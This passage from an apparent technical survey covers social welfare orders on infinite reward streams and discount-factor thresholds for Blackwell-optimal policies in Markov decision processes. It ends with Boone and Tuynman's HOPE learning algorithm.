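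1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q1, q2, q3 and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at time t if q_t < r and a 0 otherwise.
2. Let y(r) be x(r) with its first 0 changed to 1. By Strong Pareto, W(y(r)) > W(x(r)), so there is an interval between the two scores.
3. Take a larger number s. The stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many rationals lie between r and s. The stream y(r) has only one more 1 than x(r). If it falls where x(s) has a 0, swap it with a 0 at a time where x(s) has a 1. By anonymity, the swap leaves the score of y(r) unchanged. Now x(s) is at least as good at every time and better at some, so W(x(s)) > W(y(r)). The interval for r therefore lies entirely below the interval for s.
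4. Every interval contains a rational number, and no two intervals overlap, so each real number r gets a rational number of its own. This is impossible, because the rationals can be listed and the reals cannot.

An order can be explicit even if no real-valued score represents it. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, give lexicographic order as an example. On streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs, the limit-discounted order is also lexicographic, comparing gain first and then bias. It has no real-valued score either, because the scores of (g, g, g, ...) and (g + 1, g, g, ...) would have to bound a separate interval for every gain g, and the real line cannot hold uncountably many non-overlapping intervals. The Basu–Mitra theorem therefore leaves open whether some explicit order without a score could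 rank all streams.

### Complete orders that nobody can describe

Svensson proved in 1980 that complete orders satisfying Strong Pareto and anonymity exist. His proof uses Szpilrajn's lemma, which extends an incomplete order to a complete one but gives no procedure for deciding the missing comparisons.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, builds such orders from a free ultrafilter, which is a collection of "large" sets of times. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. A set is large if it leaves out only finitely many times or contains a large set, and the intersection of two large sets is large. One can then rank u at least as good as v if u's running total is at least v's at a large set of times.

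This rule ranks every pair. For the factorial pair at r = 0.9, u is ahead exactly when a_t = 1, so the ranking depends on whether those times form a large set, and the definition of an ultrafilter allows either answer. Nobody can settle this by writing down a particular free ultrafilter, because proving that one exists requires a form of the axiom of choice. This axiom of set theory allows infinitely many arbitrary selections without a rule for making them.

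In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that no complete order satisfying anonymity and weak Pareto has an explicit description. An order is "explicit" in this sense if its existence can be proved without the axiom of choice. Lauwers and William Zame independently confirmed versions of the conjecture.

Lauwers uses a theorem that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. If someone colours every pair of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same holds for triples, or for sets of any fixed finite size, but it can fail for colourings of infinite sets. In a non-Ramsey colouring, every infinite set of whole numbers has infinite subsets of both colours. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice do not prove that such a colouring exists.

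Lauwers shows that a complete order with the two axioms would supply one. Take any infinite set of times n1, n2, n3, ... in increasing order. Stream A pays 1 from n1 until n2, from n3 until n4 and so on. Stream B pays 1 in the gaps, from n2 until n3, from n4 until n5 and so on. All other rewards are 0. Colour the set red if B is strictly better than A, and blue otherwise. Every set then has an infinite subset of the other colour:

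- If the set is red, remove n1. The new A is the old B, and the new B is the old A without its first run of 1s. The new A is therefore strictly better, and the subset is blue.
- If the set is blue because A is strictly better, remove n1 again, so that the streams change places. Also remove enough later times to merge some of the new B's runs, until it has gained back as many 1s as it lost. By anonymity, it doesn't matter where finitely many 1s fall, so the new B is at least as good as the old A. The new A is no better than the old B, so the subset is red.
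- If the set is blue because A and B are equally good, remove n2 and n3, n6 and n7, and so on. Stream A takes over infinitely many of B's runs and becomes strictly better, and the previous step then gives a red subset.

This argument requires only that improvements at infinitely many times make a stream strictly better and that no improvement makes a stream worse, which is a weaker assumption than Strong Pareto.

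*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) uses probability instead. In a version of the argument for streams of 0s and 1s, suppose we generate two streams, u and v, by tossing fair coins, and that the event "u is better than v" has a well-defined probability. Reordering finitely many entries in both streams does not change which is better, and by a theorem of Hewitt and Savage, an event with this symmetry has probability 0 or 1. "u is better" and "v is better" are equally likely, so both have probability 0, and almost all streams are equally good. But changing a random stream's first entry from 0 to 1 gives another typical stream, which Strong Pareto ranks strictly higher. This contradiction shows that the order must involve sets with no well-defined probability. Proving that such sets exist also requires the axiom of choice.

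Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* concludes that the axioms behind almost all of formal economics neither prove nor refute the existence of such an order. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to Zame's first theorem but find that it does not affect the remaining results.

These theorems show that every explicit rule satisfying both axioms leaves some pair of reward streams unranked, though not necessarily the same pair for every rule. Extra smoothing can rank the factorial pair, but no explicit series of such repairs can produce a complete order.

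### Rearrangements of infinitely many rewards

All of these theorems use anonymity only for finite swaps. Strong anonymity, which covers every rearrangement, contradicts Strong Pareto. *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber, 2020) gives the example of the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Because it has infinitely many 1s and 0s, it can be rearranged into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Strong anonymity makes the two streams equally good, but Strong Pareto ranks the second strictly higher because it is better at time 2 and the same at every other time.

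Some infinite rearrangements are compatible with Strong Pareto. Demichelis and colleagues start from a 2007 theorem by Mitra and Basu, under which a collection of rearrangements is compatible with Strong Pareto exactly when it is a group and each rearrangement in it is cyclic. A group contains the combination of any two of its members and the reverse of each. A cyclic rearrangement, when repeated, returns every reward to its original place after finitely many rounds. If some reward never returned, one could put 1s along the second half of its endless path and 0s everywhere else. The rearrangement would then shift the row of 1s by one place, adding or removing a 1 and changing nothing else.

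Swapping the rewards at times 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on is a cyclic permutation, because doing it twice restores the stream. An order can therefore satisfy Strong Pareto and still treat (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) as equally good. Lauwers's ultrafilter order treats them as equally good if its ultrafilter contains the set of even times, because the two streams have equal running totals at those times.

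Adding stationarity rules this out, as the discussion of the delayed stream showed. In terms of swaps, stationarity also requires indifference when the swapping starts one step later, at times 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Combining these two cyclic swaps gives a permutation that is not cyclic.

Demichelis and colleagues show that stationarity still permits some infinite rearrangements, but within a large family of these, every permitted rearrangement leaves infinitely many time steps unchanged. Mitra showed in 2007 that overtaking and catching-up permit no systematic extension beyond finite rearrangements. Asheim and colleagues report a 2012 result by Lauwers that a maximal group of cyclic rearrangements also has no explicit description, which hinders the search for the strongest anonymity axiom compatible with Strong Pareto.

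### Weaker Pareto axioms

One response is to require a strictly higher rank only for more extensive improvements. Each axiom below applies when one stream is at least as good as another at every time, and states how often it must be better to rank strictly higher. The last column gives the sets of possible rewards for which a real-valued score can satisfy both the axiom and anonymity. It combines results collected by Dubey and colleagues and by Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, except for the last row, which follows from the properties of the average.

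| Axiom | Improvement required | Reward sets that allow a score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | at one time | none with two or more levels |
| Infinite Pareto | at infinitely many times | none with two or more levels |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | at a fraction of times that does not tend to 0 | none with two or more levels |
| Lower asymptotic Pareto | at a fraction of times that stays above some positive number | finite sets |
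| Asymptotic density-one Pareto | at a fraction of times that tends to 1 | finite sets |
| Almost weak Pareto | at all but finitely many times | sets with no copy of the integers |
| Weak Pareto | at every time | sets with no copy of the integers |
| Uniform Pareto | at every time, by some fixed amount | all bounded sets |

The result in the second row comes from Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*. It means that ignoring one-time rewards, as the average does, is not enough to make a score possible. When there are finitely many reward levels, the long-run average, with lower limits where necessary, is a score that satisfies lower asymptotic Pareto. Each improvement is then at least as large as the smallest gap between levels, so the average rises if the fraction of improved times stays above some positive number.

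A set of reward levels contains a copy of the integers if some of its levels are ordered like ..., −1, 0, 1, ..., with no first or last. The levels ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... are one example. Fair coin tosses can produce all of them as expected rewards in an MDP whose only rewards are 0 and 1. On streams with these entries, no score satisfies anonymity together with even weak Pareto.

Dubey and Laguzzi settled the almost-weak-Pareto row in a paper dated October 2026. Dubey and Mitra had found the same condition for weak Pareto in 2011, so the condition does not become stricter when improvements that miss finitely many times also count. When the possible rewards are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new score ranks streams first by how often the lowest reward occurs, with fewer occurrences being better. If the counts are equal and finite, it compares the second-lowest reward, and so on. Once a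 reward occurs infinitely often in both streams, higher rewards no longer matter. There are few enough possible comparisons for real numbers to represent the resulting order.

This score also satisfies stationarity and strong anonymity. An earlier example, the smallest reward in the stream, violates stationarity. It ranks (1, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 3, 3, ...) as equally good, but ranks the second higher once their shared first reward is removed.

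The new score, however, leaves out most of what a reinforcement learning agent could achieve. It ranks (2, 1, 2, 1, ...) no higher than (1, 1, 1, ...), because the lowest reward, 1, occurs infinitely often in both. The average reward of the first stream is 1/2 higher.

Dubey and Laguzzi also prove that if the possible rewards include a subset ordered like the integers, no complete order satisfying anonymity and almost weak Pareto can be described explicitly. So whenever a score is impossible under these two axioms, so is an explicit lexicographic rule. Dubey and colleagues found a similar result for asymptotic density-one Pareto: a score exists if the set of possible rewards is finite, but if it is infinite, neither a score nor an explicit rule exists.

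Asheim and colleagues keep strong anonymity and ask how sensitive a ranking can still be to a single entry. Under four further axioms, including continuity and a mild preference for equality, raising one entry can improve a stream only if all but finitely many of the others exceed it by some fixed margin. Raising the first reward to 1/2 can therefore improve (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), but no increase in the first reward can improve (0, 0, 0, ...). They accept this limit because different climate policies lead to different people being born, so there is no natural way to match the people in one future with those in another.

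### Incomplete orders and infinite totals

Another response is to accept that some pairs remain unranked. The grading principle is the smallest order that satisfies Strong Pareto and anonymity. It ranks u at least as good as v if some finite rearrangement of u is at least as good as v at every time. In 2007 Basu and Mitra proposed a larger order, which ranks u at least as good as v if, for some time T, the total of u through T is at least that of v and u is at least as good as v at every later time.

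The Basu–Mitra order cannot compare (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with its delayed version, whatever payment fills the gap. Jonsson and Voorneveld show that whenever the Basu–Mitra, overtaking or catching-up order ranks one stream at least as good as another, the limit-discounted order does too. They also give partial results for streams without an average. Under the limit-discounted order, a payment at least as large as the upper limit of the running average is enough to compensate for a delay, and a payment no larger than the lower limit never more than compensates for it. They leave characterising the order beyond their original domain to future work, because the relations between Abel and Cesàro limits are complicated.

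Ord assigns every stream a hyperreal total rather than a real one. With a particular ultrafilter, these totals rank streams exactly as Lauwers's order of running totals does. They also measure how much better one stream is than another. Replacing the first reward of (1, 1, 1, ...) with 0 lowers the total from ω to ω − 1. A stream that has a reward of 1 at square-numbered times and 0 at all others has a total of √ω, rounded down, although its average is 0.

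These scores satisfy both Strong Pareto and anonymity without contradicting the Basu–Mitra theorem, because the last step of its proof fails for hyperreal numbers. The scores of x(r) and y(r) are infinite numbers that differ by 1, and the interval between them need not contain a rational. The hyperreals can contain uncountably many disjoint intervals of this kind.

The results of Lauwers and Zame still apply. Ord acknowledges that the ranking must be either incomplete or dependent on the axiom of choice, and mostly accepts only comparisons that hold under every ultrafilter. In the factorial example, the total of u is 1 under some ultrafilters and 0 under others, so comparing it with 0.9 gives no definite answer. Ord's suggestion of averaging over ultrafilters is harder to apply here than to a two-step cycle, because the fraction of times at which a_t = 1 keeps oscillating between about 1/2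 and 1.

Ord also has no principled reason for ending the sum at ω, since ω/2 lies beyond every finite time too. Infinite totals do not produce a best policy in the lock-in problem either. Locking in at step n gives a total of (1 − 1/n)(ω − n + 1), so waiting one more step always increases the total by an infinite amount. Ord does not offer the method as a solution to problems with infinitely many options.

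## A small lasting gain that a discount factor of 0.99 rejects

An agent runs an old machine that pays 1 per step. At any step it can instead upgrade, which pays nothing at that step and leads to a new machine that pays 1.01 at every step afterwards. Never upgrading yields 1, 1, 1, ..., and upgrading at once yields 0, 1.01, 1.01, .... The discounted values of these two streams are

1/(1 − γ) and 1.01γ/(1 − γ),

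so upgrading is better only if γ exceeds 1/1.01, or about 0.9901. At γ = 0.99 the values are 100 and 99.99, and the agent keeps the old machine. Upgrading has the larger gain, 1.01 against 1, so the average-reward, bias and Blackwell criteria all favour it.

The agent faces the same choice at every later step, and with γ = 0.99 it declines every time. After 101 steps it has earned exactly as much as if it had upgraded at once, but after a million steps it has earned about 9,999 less. Declining is correct if γ stands for a real 1% chance per step that the process ends, but not if the designers added γ only to make the sums finite.

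Upgrading lowers the reward by 1 now and raises it by 0.01 at every later step. At an interest rate of ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, the later gains are worth 0.01/ρ, so upgrading is better when ρ is below 1%. For a gain of δ per step, the threshold is ρ = δ, or γ = 1/(1 + δ). A gain of 0.001 therefore requires a γ above 0.9990, and a gain of 0.0001 requires one above 0.9999. Whatever γ < 1 a designer fixes in advance, some lasting improvements will be small enough that the agent rejects them.

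Setting γ separately for each problem requires knowing the threshold. Dewanto and Gallagher found it to be about 0.83 on one grid-navigation task, but even within one family of tasks it varied with the number of states and with a constant in the reward function.

### Optimal at γ = 3/4 but not Blackwell optimal

A discount factor γ may be too low to find the Blackwell-optimal policy even when that policy is optimal at γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this with a deterministic MDP with one choice among three actions. Action A gives a reward of 1. Action B gives 0, then 6, then −8. Action C gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. All later rewards are 0. The discounted values are 1 for A, 6γ − 8γ² for B, and 1 − (1 − 4γ/3)² for C.

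| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |
| limit at 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.89 |

Action A is optimal up to γ = 1/4 and again from γ = 1/2 onwards, while B is better in between. A is the only Blackwell-optimal action, but C ties with it at γ = 3/4, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that discount factor may return C. All three actions have a gain of 0, so all are average-optimal, although Grand-Clément and Petrik say that C is not. C has a lower bias than A, 8/9 instead of 1.

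For discount factors above 1/2, an exact algorithm can make the wrong choice only at γ = 3/4, where A and C tie. In any finite MDP, such ties occur only at isolated discount factors. An approximate algorithm can make the wrong choice over a wider range, because the value of C is within 0.001 of the value of A for every γ from about 0.727 to 0.773.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In this example it is 3/4. Both this factor and a Blackwell-optimal policy exist in every finite MDP because no two policies switch order above the last crossing point. Dewanto and Gallagher's critical discount factor is the point from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Here it is 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that the two factors are often confused in the literature.

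Raising γ until the policy stops changing does not reliably find the Blackwell discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any division of the range from 0 to 1 into an odd number of intervals, some MDP has two policies that alternate as the only optimal policy from one interval to the next. One policy collects a reward of 1 and stops. The other collects a finite sequence of rewards, so its discounted value is a polynomial in γ, and the rewards can be chosen so that this polynomial crosses 1 at any given points. The optimal policy can therefore be the same at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and still change at 0.9999.

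### Bounds from the roots of polynomials

Given an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor, one can avoid this problem by solving a single discounted MDP at the bound. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive such a bound from the spacing between a polynomial's roots.

1. The ratio of polynomials that gives a policy's discounted value has the determinant of I − γP as its denominator, where P is the transition matrix.
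2. Subtracting one policy's value from another's and clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial of degree at most 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. It is zero wherever the two values cross.
3. This polynomial is also zero at γ = 1. The rows of P sum to 1, so both determinants vanish there.
4. The crossing point and 1 are therefore two roots of one polynomial. A theorem that Rump proved in 1979 gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

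Suppose that all probabilities and rewards are multiples of 1/m, and that no reward exceeds R/m in absolute value. The Blackwell discount factor is then below 1 − η, where

η = 1/[2N^(N/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^N], with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S × R × m^(2S) × 4^S.

A bound on the Blackwell discount factor requires a limit on how finely rewards can vary, because otherwise the gain from an upgrade could be arbitrarily small. In the machine example, multiplying all rewards by 100 turns them into the integers 100, 0 and 101 without changing how policies rank. With S = 2, m = 1 and R = 101, L is 6,464 and η is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The bound is correct but very loose, because the true Blackwell discount factor is 0.0099 below 1.

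*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) obtains a much tighter bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is discount-optimal exactly when no change of action in one state improves it. The threshold must then be a discount factor at which one such change neither raises nor lowers the policy's value, and the polynomials have degree at most S − 1.

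They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ, so the question becomes how close a positive root can be to 0. In the machine example with the scaled rewards, upgrading breaks even when 1/ρ − 100 = 0, or equivalently 1 − 100ρ = 0.

A classical bound by Cauchy implies that such a polynomial has no positive root smaller than 1/(2H) if its coefficients are whole numbers no larger than H in absolute value. The first nonzero coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value. When ρ is below 1/(2H), the later terms cannot cancel the first nonzero term because their sum relative to it is at most H(ρ + ρ² + ...), which is less than 1.

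For whole-number rewards of absolute value at most W and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, the result is that the threshold for ρ is at least

1/[4W × M^(S−1) × C],

where C is the number of ways to choose half of S + 1 items, rounding the half down. In the machine example W = 101, M = 1 and C = 3, so the threshold is at least 1/1,212. Any γ above 0.9992 is then certain to give the right answer.

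### Problems with thresholds extremely close to 1

Some small problems need a γ very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a chain of states in which the agent can stay in the first state for zero reward or try to reach the last state, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. In one version with ten states, each try gives a reward of −1 and moves the agent to the second state with probability 1/10. From each later state before the last, the agent advances one state with probability 1/10 and otherwise returns to the first.

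Each try succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹, so the agent loses a billion units of reward on average before it reaches the last state. The upgrade then returns one billionth of that loss per step, so the agent prefers to try only when γ exceeds about 1 − 10⁻⁹. At γ = 0.9999, it rests forever and has a gain of 0, although trying until it succeeds would give a gain of 1.

The table gives values of 1 − γ, so a smaller number means a discount factor closer to 1. The second row is the earlier choice between collecting and climbing, whose threshold is γ = 5/6.

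| Problem | Blackwell discount factor | Bound by Grand-Clément and Petrik | Bound by Allamigeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine upgrade, 2 states | 0.0099 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0008 |
| Collect or climb, 2 states | 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.008 |
| Chain, 10 states | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁵⁵³ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The chain shows that any general bound must include the factor M^(S−1). Whether it must also include C is an open problem.

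The chain no longer has this effect without randomness, and the known deterministic examples are less extreme. Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic problems in which the gap between the threshold and 1 shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the number of states, though more slowly than their bound allows.

A policy with the largest gain is easier to find than a Blackwell-optimal one. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), by Allamigeon and colleagues, considers a separate threshold for each level of Veinott's hierarchy. For the first level, the gain, it cites a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson on deterministic games, which implies that a γ above 1 − 1/(8WS³) is enough, where S is the number of states and W is the largest absolute reward. With 50 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, this threshold is one millionth below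 1, while the general bound for Blackwell optimality is about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1.

### Random changes to the rewards

Thresholds very close to 1 may be rare when the rewards are not specially chosen. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies games in which two players with opposite aims move a token along the arrows of a network. If one player controls every position, the game is a deterministic MDP. An adversary chooses the network and the rewards, and then independent random noise changes each reward slightly.

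For a network with n positions and m arrows, they prove that the Blackwell threshold exceeds 1 − 1/x with probability at most

92m²n²(φ + 1) × [1 + ln(mx)/θ]/x,

where φ is the highest density of the noise and θ measures how quickly large noise becomes unlikely. Take 10 positions, 20 arrows and noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives φ = 5 and θ = 10. The probability of a threshold less than 10⁻¹² below 1 is then under 1 in 10,000.

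In the machine example, the threshold is extremely close to 1 only if the new machine pays just slightly more than the old one. If this kind of noise affects both payments, the difference falls between 0 and one millionth with probability at most 5 in a million. Noise also breaks exact ties, such as the tie in bias between receiving a reward now and receiving it one step later. Asadi and colleagues prove that the Blackwell-optimal pair of strategies is unique with probability 1.

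This result is less reassuring for problems whose designers set rewards to exact values such as 0 and 1, because ties are common in those problems. Noise in the rewards also doesn't help with the ten-state chain, whose threshold is close to 1 because success is very unlikely.

Asadi and colleagues use their result to analyse a version of policy iteration, the standard algorithm that repeatedly replaces actions with better ones. Their version solves the game at discount factors of 0, 0.63, 0.86, 0.95 and so on, and stops when the solution passes an optimality test at the target discount factor. Its expected running time is polynomial. They note that this bound cannot extend to random transitions, because earlier work found MDPs on which policy iteration takes more than polynomial time even after random perturbation.

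### Exact algorithms

Many algorithms for discounted problems slow down as γ approaches 1. Value iteration repeatedly updates every state's estimated value from the values of its successors, and each round is guaranteed only to shrink the error by a factor of γ. Cutting the error to a thousandth of its initial size can take about 690 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 7 billion at γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹.

Linear programming avoids this slowdown. It finds the smallest values v(s) that satisfy

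v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state s and action a. Its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, and the digits in Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Solving one linear program at the bound therefore gives a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time for any finite MDP with rational data. For two-player games, Allamigeon and colleagues describe polynomial-time computation as an open question.

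Other algorithms never assign a number to γ. One, which Grand-Clément and Petrik trace to Smallwood (1966) and Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), solves the same linear program with Laurent series in place of numbers. These are series in ρ, like the earlier expansion into gain, bias and higher-order terms, and the first term on which two series differ determines which is larger. In the machine example, the net benefit of upgrading is 1/ρ − 100, which counts as positive because its first term, 1/ρ, is positive. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, needs only arithmetic and comparisons, so it also works on these series. It finishes after finitely many operations, but Grand-Clément and Petrik know of no useful bound on the number.

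A second method extends the nested equations for the gain and bias to S + 1 levels. O'Sullivan and Veinott showed in 2017 how to solve each level with three linear programs, so a ten-state problem requires 33. Their method runs in polynomial time. As of 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either this method or the one that uses Laurent series.

Boone and Tuynman cite a more recent approach by Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (2025). A policy's discounted value is a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of polynomials, so one can compare policies near γ = 1 without choosing a γ. The value of climbing minus the value of collecting has the numerator −1 + 1.8γ − 0.72γ², which is 0.08 at γ = 1, and a denominator that is positive for every γ below 1, so climbing is better for every γ close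 enough to 1. If the numerator is zero at γ = 1, one divides it by 1 − γ and checks again. For example, the value of selling the job minus the value of working is 2(1 − γ)/(2 − γ). Dividing the numerator by 1 − γ leaves 2, so selling is better.

### Rounding errors when γ is too close to 1

In theory, any γ above the Blackwell discount factor gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that on a computer with limited precision, a γ too close to 1 may give a policy that is only gain-optimal or bias-optimal, because the computed values are almost the same as their limits.

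Rounding can erase the difference between selling and working in the job example. Adding 1 to the reward at every step, including after the job ends, makes the values large. At γ = 0.999, selling is worth 1,002 and working about 1,001.998. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, which is enough to distinguish these values. At γ = 0.9999, the values are 10,002 and about 10,001.9998. Neighbouring single-precision numbers of this size are about 0.001 apart, so both values round to 10,002 and the two choices tie, as they do under the bias criterion.

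Raising γ further can also hide differences in bias. At γ = 0.9999999 the values are around ten million, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1 apart. Two policies with the same gain and biases that differ by 0.4 may then have the same computed value. This error is more serious than the first because a policy with a smaller bias gives up reward, while the Blackwell criterion's preference for earlier reward never increases the total.

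Double precision, with about 16 digits, allows discount factors closer to 1 but doesn't remove the problem. For the ten-state chain, Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, where discounting no longer makes the sums of rewards finite.

Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that γ should lie between the critical discount factor and an upper limit that depends on the implementation. If the critical factor is above that limit, no suitable γ exists, and one has to use exact arithmetic or compute the gain and bias separately. They also cite a reason to choose a γ below the critical factor. Petrik and Scherrer found in 2008 that when rewards are sparse and the algorithm only approximates the values, a lower γ can reduce approximation error by more than the error it introduces by changing the objective.

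### Uncertain transition probabilities

The thresholds also depend on transition probabilities that designers often have to estimate. A robust MDP replaces each estimate with a set of possible probabilities and ranks policies by their worst-case value over that set.

Suppose an upgrade succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the agent still has the old machine. Each attempt gives up a reward of 1 for an expected gain of 0.01p per step, so upgrading is worthwhile when ρ is below 0.01p. If the designers know only that p is between 0.5 and 0.9, a robust agent plans for p = 0.5 and upgrades only when γ is above about 0.995. At γ = 0.993 it keeps the old machine, while an agent that trusts an estimate of 0.9 upgrades. If p could be 0, an agent that keeps trying to upgrade could earn nothing forever, so a robust agent keeps the old machine at every γ.

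Goyal and Grand-Clément proved in 2022 that a robust Blackwell-optimal policy exists under two conditions. First, the probabilities for each state and action must vary independently of those for the others. Second, each set of possible probabilities must have finitely many corner points, as an interval or a polygon does. The worst case then always occurs at a corner. There are only finitely many combinations of policies and corners, so their values cross finitely often, as in an ordinary MDP.

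Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the Blackwell discount factor also exists here and that their bound still holds if the probabilities at every corner are multiples of 1/m. This is true, for example, if each probability can differ from its estimate by up to a fixed multiple of 1/m. If the limit instead applies to the sum of the differences, m doubles.

Solving the discounted robust problem at the bound with value iteration or policy iteration then gives a robust Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik present this as the first algorithm for the task, though value iteration could need an enormous number of rounds with a discount factor so close to 1. The older exact methods don't apply because they rely on linear programs, and nobody knows a linear program for robust MDPs. The counting argument fails for sets with curved boundaries because they have infinitely many corner points.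 In 2023 Grand-Clément and Petrik left those sets for future work, along with sets in which the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on one another.

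## Two policies whose long-run averages may be equal

The exact algorithms above require every reward and transition probability, but a learning agent has to estimate these from noisy experience. Boone and Tuynman open their paper with a two-state problem in which one unknown number is enough to cause difficulty. Staying in state 1 gives a mean reward of 2 per step, and staying in state 2 gives 2 + θ. Moving from state 1 to state 2 gives a mean reward of 0, and moving back gives 3. Each observed reward also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows everything except θ, which is close to 0.

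The two policies that matter most are "settle in 1", which stays in state 1 and moves there from state 2, and "settle in 2", which does the same for state 2. From either starting state, their gains are 2 and 2 + θ, respectively. Only "settle in 1" has the largest gain if θ is negative, and only "settle in 2" does if θ is positive. If θ is 0, the gains are equal and the expected rewards are as follows.

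| Start | Settle in 1 | Settle in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 2, 2, ... | 0, 2, 2, ... |
| State 2 | 3, 2, 2, ... | 2, 2, 2, ... |

"Settle in 1" is better at the first step and equal afterwards, so it ranks higher by Strong Pareto alone. Its bias is higher by 2 from state 1 and by 1 from state 2, and it is discount-optimal at every γ.

The obvious way to learn is to average the observed rewards for staying in state 2, subtract 2 to estimate θ, and adopt the best policy of the estimated model. This works for θ = 0.01, where the estimate has the wrong sign with probability 16% after 10,000 samples and less than 0.1% after 100,000. But if θ = 0, the estimate is positive with probability 1/2, and the agent then picks the wrong policy, however many samples it collects.

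Two policies can also tie exactly at a fixed discount factor, but that tie is harmless because policies with the same discounted value are equally good. Here the gains are equal and the policy with the higher bias is better, so an arbitrarily small error in the gain can reverse the ranking even though the biases differ by 2.

The agent also can't solve the problem by estimating how high γ needs to be, because the threshold rises to 1 as the lasting gain θ shrinks to 0, as with the machine upgrade. At θ = 0 there is no threshold, because "settle in 1" is optimal at every γ.

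### Treating near-ties as ties

No test can establish that θ is 0, since a θ of one billionth would produce almost the same data. Boone and Tuynman's solution is to assume a tie for as long as the data allow it. If θ is not 0, the agent will eventually be able to reject the tie. Their algorithm, HOPE (Higher Order Policy iteration Epsilonized), repeats these steps:

1. Estimate all rewards and transition probabilities from the t observations so far.
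2. Set a tolerance of ε = t^(−1/4).
3. Run policy iteration on the estimated model, but replace an action only if another is better by more than ε.
4. In each state, keep every action within ε of the best. Compare these actions on the next order of bias, again with tolerance ε, and continue up to the desired order.
5. Recommend any policy that uses only the remaining actions. Then take a random action, observe the result and start again.

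Suppose that after a million steps the estimate of θ is 0.003 and policy iteration begins with "settle in 2". In state 1, moving looks better than staying by 0.003, which is within the tolerance of 0.032, so both actions remain. The algorithm then compares them using −h as the reward, as in the queueing example. Under "settle in 2", −h is 2.003 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the algorithm switches to staying in state 1. Once the policy stays in both states, moving out of state 2 yields 3 instead of 2.003. That difference far exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm switches there too and arrives at "settle in 1".

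The tolerance has to shrink, or HOPE would treat a real difference as a tie forever. It also has to shrink more slowly than the estimation error, which falls roughly as t^(−1/2). In this example, random exploration samples the uncertain reward about once every four steps.

| Steps | Tolerance | Standard error of the estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
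| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

At θ = 0, the estimate exceeds the tolerance with probability about 6% after 100 steps and less than one in a million after 10,000. With a tolerance of t^(−1/2), this probability would stay at 31%. Boone and Tuynman's proof works when the tolerance is t raised to any power between −1/2 and 0.

Because the tolerance shrinks slowly, HOPE takes a long time to reach the right answer when θ is small and positive. At θ = 0.01, it keeps recommending "settle in 1" until about 100 million steps have passed. An agent that started in state 1 and settled in 2 would have made up its initial loss after about 200 steps.

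Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation tends to 0 at every order, from the gain through the bias to Blackwell optimality. Their proof also shows that for any δ above 0, there is a time after which HOPE never errs again, with probability at least 1 − δ. HOPE therefore makes only finitely many errors, with probability 1. But the time after which it stops erring depends on the smallest nonzero differences between actions in the true model, which the agent doesn't know.

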